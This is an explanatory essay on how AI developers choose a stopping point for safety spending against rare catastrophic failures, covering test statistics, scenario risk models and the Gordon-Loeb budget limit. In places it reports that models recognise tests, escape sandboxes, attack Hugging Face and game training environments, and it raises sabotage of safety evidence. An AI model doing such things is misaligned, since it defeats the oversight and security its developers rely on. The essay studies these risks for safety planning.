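# How AI developers decide how much protection against rare, severe failures is enough

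## What has to be decided, and who decides it

Companies that develop advanced AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, face *rare, severe risks*, which are possible failures that are unlikely in any given year, would do enormous harm, and have little or no precedent. A developer can make such a failure less likely or less harmful by giving up money, staff, computing power, time, or a product it could have sold. Whatever it gives up for this purpose is *protection*. A developer can always add a little more protection, so it has to stop somewhere, and the level at which it stops is its *stopping point*.

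Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that nobody can reduce risks "to precisely zero", though he thinks the right choices can make them very small. One obstacle is that safeguards are imperfect. The computer scientist Stephen Casper, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, describes well-developed safeguards for models that stay on their developer's own servers: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and watching for suspicious users. Using all of them makes a model very secure, but not perfectly secure. Casper also points to a conflict that better engineering does not remove. A model that can help with legitimate virology can probably help with a dangerous pathogen too, so minimizing the risk also makes the model less useful.

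In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told investors that its models may recognise when they are being tested, which makes the results less informative, and that some abilities may be discovered only after release (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*).

Stopping safety work is therefore a decision, even when nobody records it as one. A company limits its safety work when it sets a budget, and it gives up whatever it would have learned from another week of testing when it picks a release date. Anthropic told investors that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also regularly judges whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

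### Probability, severity and what remains

Car airbags pose the same problem. The newsletter Platypus Economics estimates that they cost the United States about $6 billion a year and prevent about 5,000 deaths, which comes to $1.2 million per life saved. The federal government values a life saved at around $10 million when assessing safety rules. That figure is based on what people will pay for small reductions in danger. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. By that measure, airbags provide about $50 billion of benefit a year, far more than they cost. At ten times the price, they would cost $60 billion and no longer be worth it, even though crashes would be just as dangerous. People still die in cars with airbags, and carmakers do not fit every device that might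 save another life.

The *probability* of a failure is the chance that it happens within a stated period, usually a year. Its *severity* is the size of the harm if it happens. Multiplying the two gives the *expected loss*, the average harm per year over a very long time. The *residual risk* is the risk that remains once the chosen protection is in place.

In an invented example, an AI developer faces a failure that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but there is no loss in almost every year and a loss a thousand times the average in the rare year when the failure happens. Spending *x* million dollars a year on protection multiplies the chance of failure by exp(−*x*/20), so each additional $20 million a year cuts the remaining chance to about 37 percent of what it was.

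| Yearly spending | Yearly chance of the failure | Expected loss that remains | Expected loss removed by the last $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | – |
| $20 million | about 1 in 2,700 | $36.8 million | $63.2 million |
| $40 million | about 1 in 7,400 | $13.5 million | $23.3 million |
| $60 million | about 1 in 20,000 | $5.0 million | $8.6 million |

The chance never reaches zero, and each step costs as much as the one before but reduces the chance by less. Real developers face a harder problem than this imaginary one. The airbag figures are based on thousands of crashes a year, but nobody has a comparable count of AI catastrophes, so a developer has to estimate both the starting chance and how much its spending reduces it.

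### The failures at issue

Four kinds of failure dominate the discussion. A model might give someone with a basic scientific education enough help to make and use a chemical or biological weapon, or might replace the few specialists a well-funded group would need to design a new one. Thieves might copy a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, and run it without its developer's safeguards. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, might escape a closed test environment and attack real systems. A *misaligned* model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might sabotage the company that relies on it, for instance by tampering with the training of later models or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its published framework for managing catastrophic risks, covers weapons,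 weight theft and sabotage in some detail.

Small versions of the test-environment failure have already happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of it. OpenAI's models, by contrast, escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. A swarm of OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, along with other targets unrelated to their task.

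The damage was minimal, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm just as misaligned but more capable might, within 6 to 12 months, be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's worry, not a measurement, but it puts the $100 billion of the invented case within the range that people in the industry take seriously. There is less evidence on biological and chemical terrorism. Casper notes that there has been no major AI-enabled incident so far and that less of the research is public.

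### What protection consists of

Developers provide some protection by assigning staff to it. From April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused work on most new product features. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly through hiring and partly because existing researchers switched to that work.

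Safety work also needs computing power. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. For research that AI carried out, the share was 12 percent. The company calls these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work. A single safeguard can use a lot of computing power. Casper says the best current methods of training a model to refuse harmful requests usually take more than a million hours of processor time.

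Security measures are often more mundane, such as giving fewer accounts standing access to the weights or blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters unless someone allows it. Time for testing is another form of protection, and Anthropic has described what a month of it achieved. In April the company froze changes to the environments in which its models learn by trial and reward. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for faults, including tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and put those environments back only after fixing them.

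Finally, a developer can delay training a model or hold back a finished one. OpenAI held back a finished model in September 2026 after poor results in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

Delay is often the most expensive form of protection, because it postpones the income the new model would bring in. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion, or about $2.7 billion a month, in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It must also reserve much of its capacity years ahead. Existing models keep selling during a delay, so the company loses only what the new one would have added. If that were a twentieth of monthly revenue, a one-month delay would cost about $136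 million, more than a year's expected loss in the invented case. Anthropic also warned investors that training pauses could leave it behind its rivals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) works out how delay affects customers. Gan imagines a developer that devotes 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers over an 18-month period of rapid progress. If the developer takes more power for safety from the customers' share, they get less service now, but better models arrive on schedule. If it takes the power from capability research, customers wait longer both for better models and for the research chips to become free to serve them.

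How much the second loss matters depends on whether those chips can serve customers. If customers would end up with less than about 63.5 percent of the computing power once the research was finished, they lose less when the developer makes room for additional safety work by slowing the research. Gan also notes that in one leading developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of spending on computing is for uses other than serving paying customers. With a research share that high, slowing research is the better option for customers in Gan's model, whatever happens to the freed chips. Delay is therefore not always the worst choice for customers. Gan's measure leaves out the developer's own profits, which matter a great deal to the people who decide.

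### Who takes part

Under Anthropic's policy, technical staff assess the risks and draft a *risk report*, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy and seeing that the work has enough resources. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the board, are told afterwards. Their explicit approval is needed only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers' models already pose.

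Outside reviewers can influence Anthropic's decisions but cannot veto them. Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain a full external review whenever a report covers models that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment publicly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of any report, though that review may stay private. In September 2026, Amodei went beyond the policy by committing the company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

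Governments also take part, though not always through binding rules. In 2026 the White House completed a framework for testing models before release, but participation is voluntary. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticises the framework for not clearly defining key terms and for exempting models that anyone can download.

Some of the people who decide in practice when to stop checking would not appear on a chart of formal responsibilities. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Each dismissal was a small decision that enough checking had been done, and the board was not involved in any of them.

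### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People arguing about AI safety often confuse three questions: how large the risk is, how large a risk is acceptable, and how much an additional unit of protection would help. Answering one does not settle the others.

The size of the risk is a matter of fact, even if it is hard to establish, and technical staff are best placed to estimate it. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the benefits are worth and who would bear the harm, and expertise in machine learning does not settle that. The effect of adding protection is a separate factual question. A developer might know that its weights are at serious risk of theft and have no idea whether ten more security engineers would make any difference.

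*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how important it is to keep the questions separate. P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The paper takes other people's estimates of that probability as given and calculates how much risk a benevolent planner for all of society would accept. In its main scenario, where AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, the planner would go ahead only if a one-off risk of extinction were below 0.28 percent. In a separate calculation, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if the risk were as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimates. The paper concludes that the world vastly underinvests in AI safety.

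That last step depends on what safety research achieves. The 10 percent is the price of removing the risk entirely, so it would do little to justify a much larger research budget unless the research reliably lowered the risk.

In a developer's daily work, too, whether the risk is acceptable can be a separate question from whether another safeguard is worth adding. Checking before every test that the environment is sealed takes so little effort that it is worth doing even when the risk is already well within acceptable bounds. In other cases the risk is far too high and more safeguards would barely reduce it, so the remaining option is to leave the model untrained or unreleased.

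Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to state the risk that remains after existing safeguards and to explain whether the benefits justify it. The list of required contents doesn't include an estimate of how much further the risk would fall if the company spent more. The closest requirement is that outside reviewers recommend ways to reduce the risk further.

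## Estimating the probability of a failure that has not yet happened

An AI developer has no past catastrophes to count, so it has to estimate the probability from tests in which nothing went badly wrong and from reasoning about how a catastrophe could happen.

### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose a developer puts a model through *n* trials of a dangerous situation and the model never fails. If the trials are independent and the chance of failure in each is *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a bound of 1 in a million requires about 3 million. If the model fails once in 3,000 trials, the bound rises to about 1 in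 630.

Real trials are rarely independent. The 3,000 trials might be 300 situations, each worded in ten ways. If a model that handles one wording handles all ten, the developer has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100.

The trials must also resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability varies greatly between settings, and nobody can measure the difference between two settings well enough to correct for it. AI models that can recognise a test add to the difficulty.

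Even ideal trials give a failure rate per trial, not per year. To estimate the yearly chance of catastrophe, the developer must also know how often the dangerous situation arises and how often a failure in it would cause great harm. In the invented case, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. If the dangerous situation arose 10,000 times a year and every failure led to the $100 billion loss, the chance of failure on each occasion would be about 1 in 10 million. The developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure to show that the chance was no higher than that. If it relied on experience instead, it would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

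Littlewood and Strigini studied systems such as aircraft computers, which were supposed to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Under their assumptions, if someone with no prior opinion of a program's reliability tests it for a time *t*₀ and sees no failure, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). The program has even odds of running for another *t*₀ without failing, and a 1 in 10 chance of running for another 9*t*₀. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

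Fixing the faults found in testing makes a system more reliable, but the gains shrink as testing continues. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that increasing testing nearly 12-fold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. Testing first reveals the faults that cause failures most often, which leaves those that are rarely triggered and hard to find.

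A good track record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a developer's methods have produced ten models, all safe, and an observer knows nothing else, a similar calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next model will be unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone confident of very high reliability must have been nearly as confident before testing began, and needs good grounds for that earlier belief.

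Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, so engineers can run far more tests. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) accepts this but argues that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the software that runs and marks the tests can be trusted.

### From small tests to large-scale use

A developer can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt might produce a refusal 9,999 times and dangerous instructions once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured the chance of a dangerous response to each prompt and called it the *elicitation probability*.

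Much of the risk comes from the few prompts most likely to elicit a failure. Jones and colleagues found that as users send more prompts, the highest elicitation probability among them rises in a fairly regular way.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance (10⁻⁸) of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance (10⁻⁶). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by a quarter with every further tenfold increase, it will be 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 3.4 for the worst of 100,000. An exponent of 3.4 is a chance of about 1 in 2,400, some 400 times the chance for the worst prompt in the 1,000-prompt test. Jones and colleagues made their forecasts this way, by fitting a line to the ten worst prompts in a small test and extending it.

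Researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In their main set of tests, the forecast was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method. They also found that an attacker who tries enough prompts will probably get the information eventually, even if no single prompt works reliably.

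The method assumes that test prompts come from the same population as real ones, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only for up to about a thousand times as many queries as in the test, and popular models receive billions of queries a day. Finally, the forecasts cover only what a model would write, such as a recipe for a poison, and not the chance that someone would use it to harm people.

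Some forecasters try to learn about large disasters from smaller ones. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of many sizes, from a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses within a few years. The AI systems estimated the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5 percent by 2030 and less than 5 percent by 2050. Accurate forecasts of smaller losses would support the forecasts of larger ones only if both kinds of loss have similar causes.

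### Building an estimate from scenarios

Analysts use *scenario modelling* to connect a model's behaviour to real-world harm. They describe each route from a source of danger to a disaster, then estimate how likely each step is and how much harm would follow. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) stress that a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities is only an input to this calculation and does not measure the risk itself.

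Murray, Quarks and colleagues carried out the whole procedure for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They listed pathways and chose nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They then split each pathway into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They divided the chance of success further into stages, such as getting into a network and moving between its machines.

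Next they estimated each quantity for attackers without AI, using past cases and intelligence about attackers, and then for attackers with AI. For one pathway, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, they recruited nine security experts. The experts looked at hacking tasks of increasing difficulty from two standard tests and judged how much an AI that could do each task would help an attacker. For every quantity they gave a best guess, a highest and lowest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed and revised their answers. Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for this one pathway, so for the other pathways the team used a language model playing five kinds of expert. Test scores can inform such estimates only while the tests remain hard enough, and some of Anthropic's no longer are.

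The last step is to combine the estimates. Suppose that in the invented case 20 groups each make five attempts a year, and each attempt must get through five stages. If each stage has a 1 in 10 chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, an attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through all five. A hundred attempts a year then give the yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, which the analyst multiplies by the loss. Murray and colleagues used ranges instead of single numbers, and drew values from them at random many times to get a spread of possible totals.

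This multiplication goes wrong if the analyst overlooks a cause that several stages share. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses an unusually capable model that gives every stage a 9 in 10 chance of success. Each stage, taken separately, would still succeed in about 1 attempt in 10, but the chance of getting through all five would be about 6 in 10,000, or 60 times the figure above. For this reason, Murray and colleagues asked their experts for the chance of success at each stage given success at the one before. They also took all the values in each run of the calculation from a single expert, so that if an expert was pessimistic about several stages, the run would reflect that.

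Safeguards can share weaknesses too. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which programs written by separate teams failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two filters that each miss 1 attack in 100 may therefore together miss many more than 1 in 10,000.

Murray and colleagues estimated that the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected yearly damage for seven of the nine pathways, most of all for amateur phishing. The estimates rose further for an AI that could do every task in the two tests. The estimated damage fell for state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would sometimes hinder the attackers. Part of the fall came from the method, because the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the original data justified, which lowered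 the averages.

Murray and colleagues could compare human experts with the language model on ransomware attacks against smaller companies. The model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compounded, so the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. The exercise is more useful for showing where experts disagree. In this case, they disagreed more about how many people would attempt attacks and how much damage the attacks would do than about whether the attacks would succeed.

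In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that high confidence in a conclusion requires extremely high confidence in each claim it depends on. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each 99 percent certain, there is only about a 90 percent chance that all ten are true.

A total probability of failure covers only the pathways that somebody thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the main weakness of current AI risk analysis. They propose that one team regularly write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium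 over Atlanta. Such work reduces the number of disasters that nobody has imagined, but no one can tell how many remain.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a developer's analysts conclude that a failure has a 1 in a million chance of happening. They have really estimated the chance of the failure *if their reasoning is sound*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it is not. If X is the failure and A means that the argument is sound, then

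P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000. The first part of the sum is 0.99 in a million and the second is 10 in a million. The total is about 1.1 in 100,000, eleven times the analysts' figure of 1 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake. If they refined the same argument until it gave 1 in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000, because the argument would still have a 1 percent chance of being wrong.

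Assuming a 1 percent chance of serious error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and retraction catches only some serious flaws. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 percent of cases. Even if an estimate's arithmetic is right, its model of the situation may leave out something important, or the theory behind the model may be false.

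Physicists faced the same problem when people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. One physicist put the chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a public talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The chance of an error in the physicist's reasoning was far larger.

Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost any alternative is higher. This correction matters much less for moderate risks. If the estimate is 10 percent, a small chance that the argument is wrong hardly changes it.

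A developer can lower the floor by finding a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. With the other figures unchanged, the total falls to about 1.1 in a million. Having two teams work from the same test results would help much less, because bad data would mislead both.

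Protection can also lower the estimated chance of failure only so far. If there is a 1 percent chance that the protection in the invented case does not work at all, no amount of spending on it will bring the yearly chance of failure below 1 in 100,000.

### The dispute over numerical estimates

Some critics think estimates of this kind do more harm than good. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) considers how a forecaster could justify a probability of human extinction from AI. One way is to use records of similar events, but there are none. Another is to use a well-tested theory, which nobody has for AI. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid strike because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics that connects impacts of different sizes.

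Narayanan and Kapoor show that success in forecasting ordinary events is almost no evidence of skill in forecasting rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among skilled general forecasters. Months of discussion changed few minds. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they added that the estimates had become no more rigorous.

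They object to governments basing costly policies on such numbers, because governments owe the public a justification, but they accept that forecasts may help companies. They are also writing about extinction, whereas a $100 billion cyberattack more closely resembles past events. However, the difficulty of checking a forecaster's record applies to any estimate as low as 1 in 1,000.

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal argue that people should examine how a disaster could actually happen and question the assumptions behind seemingly precise figures. They apply this to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded cheating during training, given the agents impossible tasks in a poorly secured test environment, and switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. An account like this suggests several repairs without any estimate of the chance of catastrophe,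 but it does not show how much to spend on them.

Defenders of numerical estimates reply that the developer has to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials when they warned against its launch. The paper argues that rough and disputed expert probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

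In the invented case, a developer's decision not to buy more protection implies an estimate of how likely failure is. The first $20 million of protection removes 63.2 percent of the expected loss. If the yearly chance of failure were about 1 in 3,200, that reduction would equal the cost of the protection. A developer that cares only about expected loss and declines to spend the money is therefore acting as if the chance were lower than that. Its staff can ask whether they believe this, even if the developer never wrote the figure down.

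This is a good reason to state the number, though it doesn't make the number accurate. Littlewood and Strigini faced similar objections from engineers who considered probabilities useless for software faults. They answered that one benefit of calculating is that it may show there are only limited grounds for confidence in a system.

A single probability can hide how little anyone knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. Lohn suggests reporting both the minimum, called *belief*, and the maximum, called *plausibility*. Two experts might both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent, even though one has solid evidence about how often such things happen and the other is making a best guess with almost no evidence.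 The second expert has much more to learn from further research.

### When more testing is worth its cost

Even when a developer is uncertain, another test is worthwhile only if a plausible result would lead the developer to act differently.

Suppose the 1 in 1,000 estimate in the invented case is an average of two possibilities: a 10 in 11 chance that the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and a 1 in 11 chance that it is 1 in 100. The developer must decide whether to buy a single $20 million package of protection that removes 63.2 percent of the risk. On the average estimate, the package reduces expected loss by $63.2 million a year, so without more information the developer should buy it.

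If the risk is really 1 in 10,000, the package saves only $6.3 million, and the developer wastes $13.7 million by buying it. A test that revealed the true risk would prevent this waste 10 times in 11, so it would be worth about $12.4 million on average, and a less reliable test would be worth less.

Now suppose the two possibilities are 1 in 500 and 1 in 2,000. Both are above 1 in 3,200, so the package is worth buying whichever is correct, and the test has no value for this decision. It could still be valuable for another decision, such as whether to release the model or whether the risk exceeds a stated maximum.

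More trials are worth running only if they have a reasonable chance of producing a result that would change the decision. After 3,000 clean trials, another 3,000 clean trials would cut the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the developer would release the model at either figure, only a failure could change its mind. If the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the extra trials have only about a 3 percent chance of producing one. The developer would probably learn more from a different kind of test, such as one that covers situations the first set left out.

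Murray, Barrett and colleagues suggest using scenario models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and directing new evaluations there. The developer should still check that the results would affect its decision, since a stage of the scenario can be very uncertain without making a difference.

The cost of a test includes any delay it causes. If the test worth $12.4 million delayed a release by a month, the delay would cost $136 million by the earlier estimate, about 11 times what the test is worth. The developer could avoid most of that cost by running the test while the model was still in training.

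## Calculating where further protection stops paying

Once a developer has estimated the risk, it can keep adding protection until the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of expected loss. Economists call this a *marginal* rule because it is applied to the next dollar rather than the whole budget. Each dollar spent before that point prevents more than a dollar of expected loss, and each dollar after it prevents less. The rule is meant for a developer that cares only about average losses, and one that also dislikes uncertainty would usually choose a different stopping point.

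### The stopping point in the invented case

In the invented case, protection makes the failure less likely but no less harmful, which economists call *self-protection*. The expected loss without protection, *E*, is $100 million a year. The cost scale, *k*, is $20 million, the yearly spending that cuts the remaining chance to about 37 percent of what it was. If the developer spends *x*, its total yearly cost is its spending plus the expected loss that remains:

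*x* + *E* × exp(−*x*/*k*)

One more dollar adds a dollar to the first term and takes (*E*/*k*) × exp(−*x*/*k*) dollars off the second. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which happens when exp(−*x*/*k*) = *k*/*E*. The best spending is therefore

*x* = *k* ln(*E*/*k*)

With these figures, that is $20 million × ln 5, or about $32.2 million a year. The chance of failure falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, leaving an expected loss of $20 million.

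The remaining loss equals *k* because each extra million dollars of spending removes about a twentieth of the expected loss that is left. That reduction is worth more than the million spent only while the remaining expected loss is above $20 million. A larger initial risk justifies a larger budget, but the developer still stops when $20 million of expected loss remains.

The total yearly cost at this point is $52.2 million, compared with $100 million for no protection. A slightly wrong budget adds little to the total, which is $53.5 million at a budget of $40 million a year. Judging spending in large blocks can still mislead. Raising the budget from $20 million to $40 million removes $23.3 million of expected loss, more than the increase costs. However, the first $12.2 million of the increase removes $16.8 million of that loss, and the other $7.8 million removes only $6.5 million.

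If *E* is smaller than *k*, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, so the developer should spend nothing. In the invented case, this happens when the starting chance is below 1 in 5,000.

### What a wrong estimate costs

The answer depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well.

| True starting chance | Expected loss without protection | Best yearly spending | Extra yearly cost of spending $32.2 million instead |
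|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | $78.2 million | $134 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $32.2 million | – |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | nothing | $24.2 million |

Errors of this size are realistic. In Murray and colleagues' work, estimates from human experts and simulated experts could differ more than tenfold for a single kind of ransomware attack.

Underestimating the chance of a severe failure is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. A developer that believes the chance is 1 in 1,000 loses far more if it is really 1 in 100 than if it is 1 in 10,000, because too much protection wastes at most the budget, while too little leaves some risk of a potentially huge loss.

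Suppose again that there is a 10 in 11 chance that the true figure is 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 11 chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, so the developer should spend $32.2 million, although that budget is wrong in either case. If it could learn the truth first, it would save about $34 million a year on average, more than the whole protection budget. (The same knowledge was worth only $12.4 million when the developer could buy just one fixed package.)

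The cost scale, *k*, is also uncertain, and its effect on the best budget is less obvious. If protection were twice as effective, with *k* at $10 million, the best budget would fall to $23 million because less spending would be needed. If *k* were $60 million, the best budget would be about $31 million, close to the original figure, but the remaining expected loss would be three times as large. If *k* were $100 million or more, protection would be too ineffective to be worth buying.

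### The 37 percent limit

For a given expected loss *E*, the best spending, *k* ln(*E*/*k*), is greatest when *k* equals *E*/*e*, where *e* is about 2.718. It then also equals *E*/*e*, or about 37 percent of the expected loss. In the invented case, the developer should never spend more than $36.8 million a year, however effective protection turns out to be. The $32.2 million budget is within that limit.

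Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb found the same limit in a 2002 model that became a standard reference on security budgets. In the Gordon-Loeb model, a company would lose a known amount if attackers breached its data. Each extra dollar spent on security lowers the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and the company stops when the last dollar reduces its expected loss by just one dollar. The best budget was below 1/*e* of the expected loss in both families of formulas that Gordon and Loeb tried for the effect of spending.

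*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) applies the model to a fictional maker of household appliances, which adds protection to each of its databases $1 million at a time. One database would cost $100 million if breached and has a 20 percent chance of a breach. The first million reduces the expected loss by $10 million, the second by $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by $1 million, so the company stops at $4 million. It spends only $3 million on an equally valuable database with an 80 percent chance of a breach, because the paper assumes that protection works better on very vulnerable data. The first million spent on that database removes $70 million of its $80 million expected loss.

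In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) proved that the limit holds for a much wider class of cases, those in which each extra dollar cuts the remaining chance of failure by no larger a percentage than the dollar before it. Suppose the best budget *x* leaves an expected loss *R*. The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by one dollar, which is a fraction 1/*R* of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction, so the original expected loss *E* must have been at least *R* × exp(*x*/*R*). Therefore *x*/*E* is at most (*x*/*R*) × exp(−*x*/*R*). Since *y* × exp(−*y*) is never greater than 1/*e* for any number *y*, *x* cannot exceed *E*/*e*.

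Lelarge's condition fits a developer that chooses among independent safeguards, each of which cuts the chance of failure by some proportion, and buys the most cost-effective ones first. It does not fit protection that works only when nearly complete. If a test environment has ten openings to the internet, closing nine may do little to stop an AI agent that searches for the tenth, and most of the benefit comes from closing the last one.

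In cases like this, the best budget can exceed 37 percent of the expected loss. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* credits Kjell Hausken with the first exceptions, some of which departed a long way from the original assumptions. Willemson then found exceptions that satisfy those assumptions. Suppose $100 million would remove a threat entirely, and spending *z* million leaves an expected loss of 100 × (1 − *z*/100)² million dollars. When *z* is 50, spending one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar, so the best budget is $50 million, half the original expected loss. Willemson showed that the best budget can come arbitrarily close to 50 percent under Gordon and Loeb's own conditions, and arbitrarily close to 100 percent if one technical requirement about how smoothly the chance of a loss declines is dropped.

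Protection also comes in discrete levels. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) adapts the Gordon-Loeb model to a planned Japanese scheme that awards companies three, four or five stars for security. A company gets no credit from customers for being halfway to the next star, so it has to compare whole levels. In the paper's simulations, generous subsidies for the lowest rating could lead companies to stay there.

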